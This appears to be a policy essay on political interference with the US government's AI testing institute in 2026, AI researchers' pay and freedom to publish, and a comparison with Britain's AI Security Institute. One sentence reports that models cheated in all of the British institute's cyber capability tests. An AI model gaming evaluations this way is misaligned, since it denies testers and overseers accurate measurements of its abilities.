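In September 2026 Trump began calling AI "super intelligence". By the end of that month NIST had retitled its AI page *Super intelligence*, and the institute took its latest name at about the same time. In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate the government's work on the technology. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists Scott Kupor, who had overseen the shrinking of the federal workforce, among its other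 leaders.

A few days later the news website The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarised the report, a White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The report also said that six months earlier Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute. If so, the White House had a part in running it from about April, well before the order to stop publishing.

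In November the Associated Press (AP) reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that, according to two former government officials, the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two sources wanted to remain anonymous to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the institute.

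Supporters of the arrangement argue that it could bring the institute more attention and money. This is plausible, because the institute had only $10 million a year and officials had apparently ignored its work during the summer. Working near decision-makers might also give its staff more influence, and some might stay for that reason.

Critics told AP that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, said decisions of great public importance were going unexplained. Others in his field also questioned what government testing was for, now that Trump had asked AI companies to police themselves. The concern about altered findings is reasonable, since a White House that wants rapid growth in AI may dislike a report that a leading American model is dangerous.

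There is no publicly documented case of anyone altering the institute's findings. The critics were describing a risk, and AP did not report that it had happened. But the halt on publishing makes alterations harder to detect. In the 1970s, lawyers could question Curtis Haire about the passages missing from his reactor reports because there was a published version to compare with his original. Outsiders cannot make that comparison if the institute publishes nothing.

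### Who left, and why

AP reported that staff had left the institute but did not say how many, when or why. There seems to be no reliable public count of the institute's staff over time. Transformer reports only a ratio, saying that the institute's British counterpart has more than three times as many people.

The institute's $10 million budget would pay for about 40 people, with nothing left for computers, if each employee cost $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and office expenses. NIST may pay some staff from other funds, so the true number could be higher. Five departures would be an eighth of a staff of 40, but they might reflect only ordinary career decisions.

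Some turnover was also predictable from the start. Rob Reich, who joined the leadership in April 2024, was on leave from Stanford. Mara Quintero Campbell was chief of staff and acting chief operating officer, and someone else was chief of staff by March 2026. Neither fact suggests that anyone left in protest. Of the three directors who left, only Kelly seems to have commented publicly on the institute's future, and she was optimistic. Nobody who left appears to have said publicly that officials had interfered with their findings, as Kevin Hall of the NIH did.

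That silence is hard to interpret. Some former staff may have had no complaint, while others may have worried about colleagues, future employers or secrets they had promised to keep. AP's sources, who were former government officials but not necessarily former testers, evidently thought that talking openly could harm people who still worked there. Their fear of repercussions is not evidence that anyone had punished a researcher.

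NIST could provide better evidence by comparing departures from the institute before and after June 2026 with those from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, whose researchers also evaluate AI but have drawn less White House attention. Testers who worked on unpublished assessments would be the most useful to interview.

The staff have less leverage than their predecessors at the same agency in 1953, who could threaten to abandon a missile programme. If the current staff resigned together, the government could give more of their work to the NSA, as some officials already wanted. Public protest might therefore speed up the transfer of testing to agencies that publish less. A researcher who wants the institute to survive has a reason to stay and say nothing, even if she disagrees with the halt.

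Members of Congress have asked about some of these events, but their questions have mostly been about how the government restricts models. In a letter on 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its limits on access to advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The letter did not focus on the institute's unpublished reports. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants to make the institute permanent by law, but this would not protect a director's job or the staff's freedom to publish unless the law included those protections.

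Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that incoming committee leaders were promising to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. From January, those committees will be able to subpoena the June instruction to stop publishing, along with drafts of any assessments the institute finished but never released.

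## Pay, freedom to publish and the supply of AI researchers to government

The US AI institute might have struggled to recruit and keep researchers under any president. AI companies pay far more than governments, and they own most of the computing power that researchers need to study the largest models. These advantages explain part of the shortage of AI researchers in government, which existed well before the interference of 2026. Governments can still recruit, however. The British government has hired more than 100 technical staff for its own institute, with maximum salaries about the same as American ones.

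### What AI researchers earn

The best evidence on pay comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which tracked 42,000 AI researchers in the United States between 2001 and 2021. The study matched people who had published scientific papers to state unemployment insurance records, which list each worker's employer and earnings every quarter. Earlier studies mostly followed researchers through their papers, so they lost track of people who joined a company and stopped publishing. The study defines "industry" as any employer other than a university, college or training school, so it includes hospitals as well as companies such as Google.

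By 2019, 68% of AI researchers worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. Over two decades, the earnings threshold for the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 a year to $1.94 million, in 2015 prices, while the threshold in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap grew about fivefold, to $1.5 million. The true gap is probably larger, because the records omit unexercised stock options.

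The $1.5 million gap applies to very few researchers, however. Between 2011 and 2021, men researching AI earned an average of $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities, while women earned $113,000 and $77,000. The university averages include some doctoral students, which makes the difference look larger. A government with a generous pay scale could compete for many of these researchers, but not for the highest paid.

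The share of academic AI researchers moving to industry each year also rose, from 2.2% to 3.4% during the 2010s and early 2020s. Researchers under 40 were the most likely to move. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which works best with huge amounts of data and computing power. Afterwards, the share of young academics moving each year to large, long-established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share moving to other firms stayed at 2.6%. Computing power may well have attracted them, but the firms with the most of it could also afford the highest salaries, so the study cannot separate the effect of computing power from that of pay.

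The increase continued under presidents of both parties and was well under way before anyone halted the US institute's publications, so political interference with government testing did not cause it. This supports the view that government would have struggled to hire AI researchers even without that interference.

### What a move says about freedom to publish

Akcigit and colleagues also measured how researchers' output changed when they left for industry, comparing them with researchers of the same age and field who moved between universities. Because both groups changed jobs, a general readiness to move does not explain the results. By the third year, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers and earning 63% more than expected from the comparison group. They also filed over six times as many patents, from a low starting point.

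The AI researchers who moved to industry could value publishing as much as the biologists Stern studied, who accepted about 17% less pay to work for science-oriented employers. If a job with freedom to publish pays $83,000, someone with the biologists' average taste for publishing would give up that freedom for a salary above $100,000, which is a raise of about 20%. The AI researchers who moved got a 63% raise, so their moves don't show that they care little about publishing.

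Some researchers who stayed in universities may have valued scientific freedom even more, while others may never have had an offer. Stern used rejected offers to put a price on that freedom, but employment records do not include them.

A fall in papers also does not necessarily mean a loss of freedom. The chance of publishing anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points, or about a third, so most people who moved still published. Some may have written fewer papers because they preferred building products, and others because their employer would not let them publish. The moves took place between 2004 and 2018, when the big companies' laboratories were fairly open. Leading AI companies have since become more secretive about how they build their models, so a researcher who joins one now may give up more freedom to publish.

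None of this is direct evidence about government staff, because state unemployment records generally omit federal employees and the study does not report on government researchers separately. Many government researchers accepted a civil service salary when they could have earned more elsewhere, so they probably care less about pay than the average academic and more about what the government does with their work. If so, higher salaries outside government would explain why few people apply, but would be a weaker explanation for a sudden rise in departures.

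### The American shortage before 2025

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise it, warned of an "alarming talent deficit" in government. Frazier writes that the commission considered this the main obstacle to the country's readiness for AI by 2025. Lynne Parker, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's first administration, also warned of a shortage and said much higher wages were drawing many experts to private laboratories.

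President Biden started a hiring drive, the AI Talent Surge, and by October 2024 the White House reported that the government had hired 250 AI practitioners. A task force planned to recruit more than 500 data scientists, software engineers and other specialists in the year from September 2024. The 250 were spread across a government of over two million people, and few of them can have been testing AI models for dangerous abilities. The figure of 250 also doesn't subtract the people who left.

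The government was therefore short of AI expertise even under a president who wanted more of it. The shortage made later losses more damaging, because an employer with few applicants will find it hard to replace a tester who leaves over interference. The new recruits were also unusually exposed to dismissal, since many would still have been on probation in February 2025, when the administration began dismissing probationary employees.

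### How Britain recruited its testers

Rishi Sunak's government launched the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, the same month as the American one. It had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024 and more than 100 by June 2026. It receives £66 million a year, or about $88 million, and has priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. The American budget of $10 million is about an eighth of the British one, according to AP. In October 2026 the British government promised another £120 million (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), nearly two years' funding at the current rate.

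The institute's salaries are high for the civil service but low for the AI industry. Its August 2026 advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* lists five pay levels, from £65,000 to £145,000. The top level consists of a basic salary of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395, which lets the institute pay specialists nearly double the basic rate. The institute also pays about £21,600 a year into the pension of an employee at that level.

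The £145,000 ceiling is about $195,000, almost the same as the $195,200 maximum on the main American civil service pay scale in 2025. Both limits are about a tenth of what the top 1% in American industry were already earning in 2021.

Many of the British staff nevertheless turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Geoffrey Irving, until recently its chief scientist, had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Why I joined AISI*, he cited the need for better coordination on AI as a reason for the move. These people resemble the zealots in Gailmard and Patty's model, who accept lower pay to influence policy.

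Recruiting is still difficult and those who came are exceptions, but they show that a government can hire some good AI researchers without matching company pay. The institute advertises access to unreleased models, research free of "product pressure" and opportunities to publish. The American institute could also offer the access and the freedom from product pressure, but after June 2026 it could hardly promise opportunities to publish.

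The British institute also hires quickly. AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). British civil service jobs normally require an open competition, which takes much longer. The commission, which enforces that rule, let the institute fill a small number of specialist posts without a competition, provided that candidates passed technical and behavioural interviews. It raised the number after monitoring the results.

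The AI Security Institute hires people of almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsors their visas, whereas most American civil service jobs are open only to citizens. About 55% of AI researchers in American industry between 2011 and 2021 were born abroad. Many of them must have become citizens since, but the citizenship rule still excludes a good part of the field.

### What the British institute publishes

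By the end of 2025, the British institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists the institute's first report on trends in AI capabilities and a paper in *Science* on how AI persuades people, based on more than 76,000 participants. In April 2026, the institute published results on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model.

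Britain's AI Security Institute kept publishing after the White House told the institute's American counterpart to stop. In July 2026 it reported that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The American assessment of GLM-5.2 had produced a similar result. The institute also reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of cyber capabilities.

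British testers are not completely free to publish, however. The institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies. Some of the American officials' reasons for secrecy evidently apply in Britain too, but the British government has addressed them without a general halt to publication.

### From safety to security

The British institute has also changed its name and focus under political instruction. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which other parts of his department would handle. The institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, with a new team on criminal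 misuse.

Kyle made the change sound smaller in his written statement to Parliament the same day, *AI Security Institute* (2025), which said the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". The institute had indeed tested models for hacking and biological risks from early on. It also continued some work on AI's effects on society after the change, including research on how chatbots sway political opinions.

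The announcement came days after the American vice-president, JD Vance, made clear at a summit in Paris that his government would not continue Biden's approach to AI safety. Kyle may have wanted to reassure Washington, but the timing alone does not prove it. Either way, he was setting an agency's priorities, and there is no public evidence that he suppressed a finding. His decision therefore does not count as political subordination, for the same reason the first American renaming did not.

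The narrowing does not seem to have stopped the institute from growing, since its technical staff roughly tripled between May 2024 and June 2026. But that is a net figure, so some staff may have resigned over the change.

In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the department that ran Britain's AI Security Institute. Computer Weekly reported a warning from one member of the House of Lords that such a reorganisation would take 12 months, "an eternity in AI". In September the government promoted the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, to vice-chair and made her security adviser to an AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her promotion suggests that the institute kept its standing, though any effect of the reorganisation on staff would take longer to appear.

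The two governments also treated ties to Anthropic differently. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, was an early investor in the company. After joining the institute, he sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest, giving up what would have become a fortune. The White House had Collin Burns removed after four days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic.

### Why two institutes are not enough

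The table shows why Britain is not a good example of what the American institute would have become without interference.

| | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | about $88 million | $10 million |
| Civil service pay ceiling | about $195,000 | about $195,000 |
| Foreign researchers | almost all nationalities, for technical roles | mostly excluded |
| First change of name and focus | February 2025 | June 2025 |
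| Director | interim, in post since 2025 | two left in 2026, then an acting head |
| Publications after June 2026 | several | one known assessment |

The British institute also faces less local competition for researchers, because most leading AI companies have their headquarters in the United States. If it keeps researchers more easily, any of these differences could be the reason. A comparison of only two institutes cannot separate the effect of politics from the effect of budget.

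The budget alone could explain the difference in staff size. The British institute has about eight times as much money and, according to Transformer, a little over three times as many people. The comparison is rough because the British institute also spends money on grants and computing, but the American institute does not look understaffed for its budget. If interference has damaged the American institute, the damage is more likely to show in who works there and what they are willing to report than in how many people it employs.

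The institutes could learn more by recording what happens to their job offers, as Stern did with biologists. Each could ask candidates about the salary and freedom to publish in their other offers. If the American institute's acceptance rate fell after June 2026 among people with similar outside offers, pay would be an unlikely explanation. It would be even less likely if the rate fell only among those who wanted to publish.

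### What researchers want from employers and countries

In *Skilled and Mobile*, Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading AI conferences, asking where they might move and why. The United States was the most popular destination, followed by Britain, Canada, Switzerland and France. Respondents most often cited professional opportunities, then lifestyle and culture, then the political climate. Just under half said a country's immigration policy was important to their decision.

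Politics therefore mattered to many AI researchers even before 2025, though less than their careers did. But "political climate" could mean many things, from a government's treatment of scientists to its views on abortion. The survey was also about countries, and someone who is happy to live in the United States may still not want to work for its government.

More recent evidence about employers is anecdotal. In early 2026, when some researchers could get pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, at least two senior OpenAI employees resigned, citing values or principles, after the company agreed to work with the Pentagon. Mint's *Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race* reports that one of them, Max Schwarzer, joined Anthropic. He also wanted to work with former colleagues and return to hands-on research. An employer's conduct can evidently influence where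 such researchers work, but both could probably find another well-paid job, which makes it much easier to leave on principle.

Akcigit and colleagues found that the American-born share of AI researchers in US industry fell from 51% in 2001–2010 to 45% in 2011–2021, while the share born in China rose from 15% to 19% and the share born in India also grew. The number of American-born researchers still rose by about 4,300, as the whole group grew from 7,500 to 18,000. These figures show how much American AI depends on immigration, but they stop in 2021 and do not record when anyone arrived or left.

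Any change since 2025 would be hard to attribute to the treatment of research, because immigration policy also changed. In September 2025, for example, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners. If a Chinese researcher finishes her doctorate in Boston in 2026 and takes a job in Singapore, a count of departures will not show whether she left because an American employer refused to pay the fee or because she feared an investigation like those of the China Initiative.

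Comparing departures among citizens and foreigners would help separate the effects of immigration policy from those of interference with research. New visa rules directly affect only foreigners, while interference could drive away both groups. If departures rose among foreigners but stayed flat among citizens, immigration policy would be the more likely cause. Citizens also matter more to the American institute because they make up most of the people it can hire.

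### Where government researchers go

No public record shows where most of the American institute's former staff went. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, joined Anthropic in 2025 to lead work on socially beneficial uses of AI. Geoffrey Irving has left the British institute for family reasons and is starting a non-profit in the San Francisco area to study alignment, or how to make AI systems behave as people intend.

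Irving once thought that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, because they had the largest models and the most access to them. In his *Reflections on AISI*, he calls this "a bad take". He still thinks companies are the best place for some experiments, but argues that their safety teams pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. He had a stake in this argument because he was about to found an independent organisation, but he had also worked both at AI companies and at AISI.

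A tester who joins a company can study a model while her colleagues are still building it and get a fault fixed the same week, both of which are harder to do from government. But before release she will normally see only her employer's models, whereas a government institute can compare models from several companies. Her employer also decides what the public learns. Sunak argued for a public institute by saying that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

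Companies put pressure on safety researchers too. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* quotes him as saying that people there constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". The quoted passage does not mention a suppressed finding, but researchers who leave government to escape political interference may face commercial interference instead.

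A non-profit evaluator can be more independent, and if a government institute has stopped publishing, the public may learn more from a tester who leaves for a non-profit than from one who stays. The tester who leaves would still have to keep the secrets she learned in government, and she would lose her direct route to officials. Irving recalls that within days of arriving at the British institute, he was asked to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in 2024.

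A researcher who left a government institute to found her own laboratory would also lose her access to models, because companies grant it to institutions. In April 2026 the British institute was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos. A researcher who left it that month would have had to ask Anthropic for permission again.
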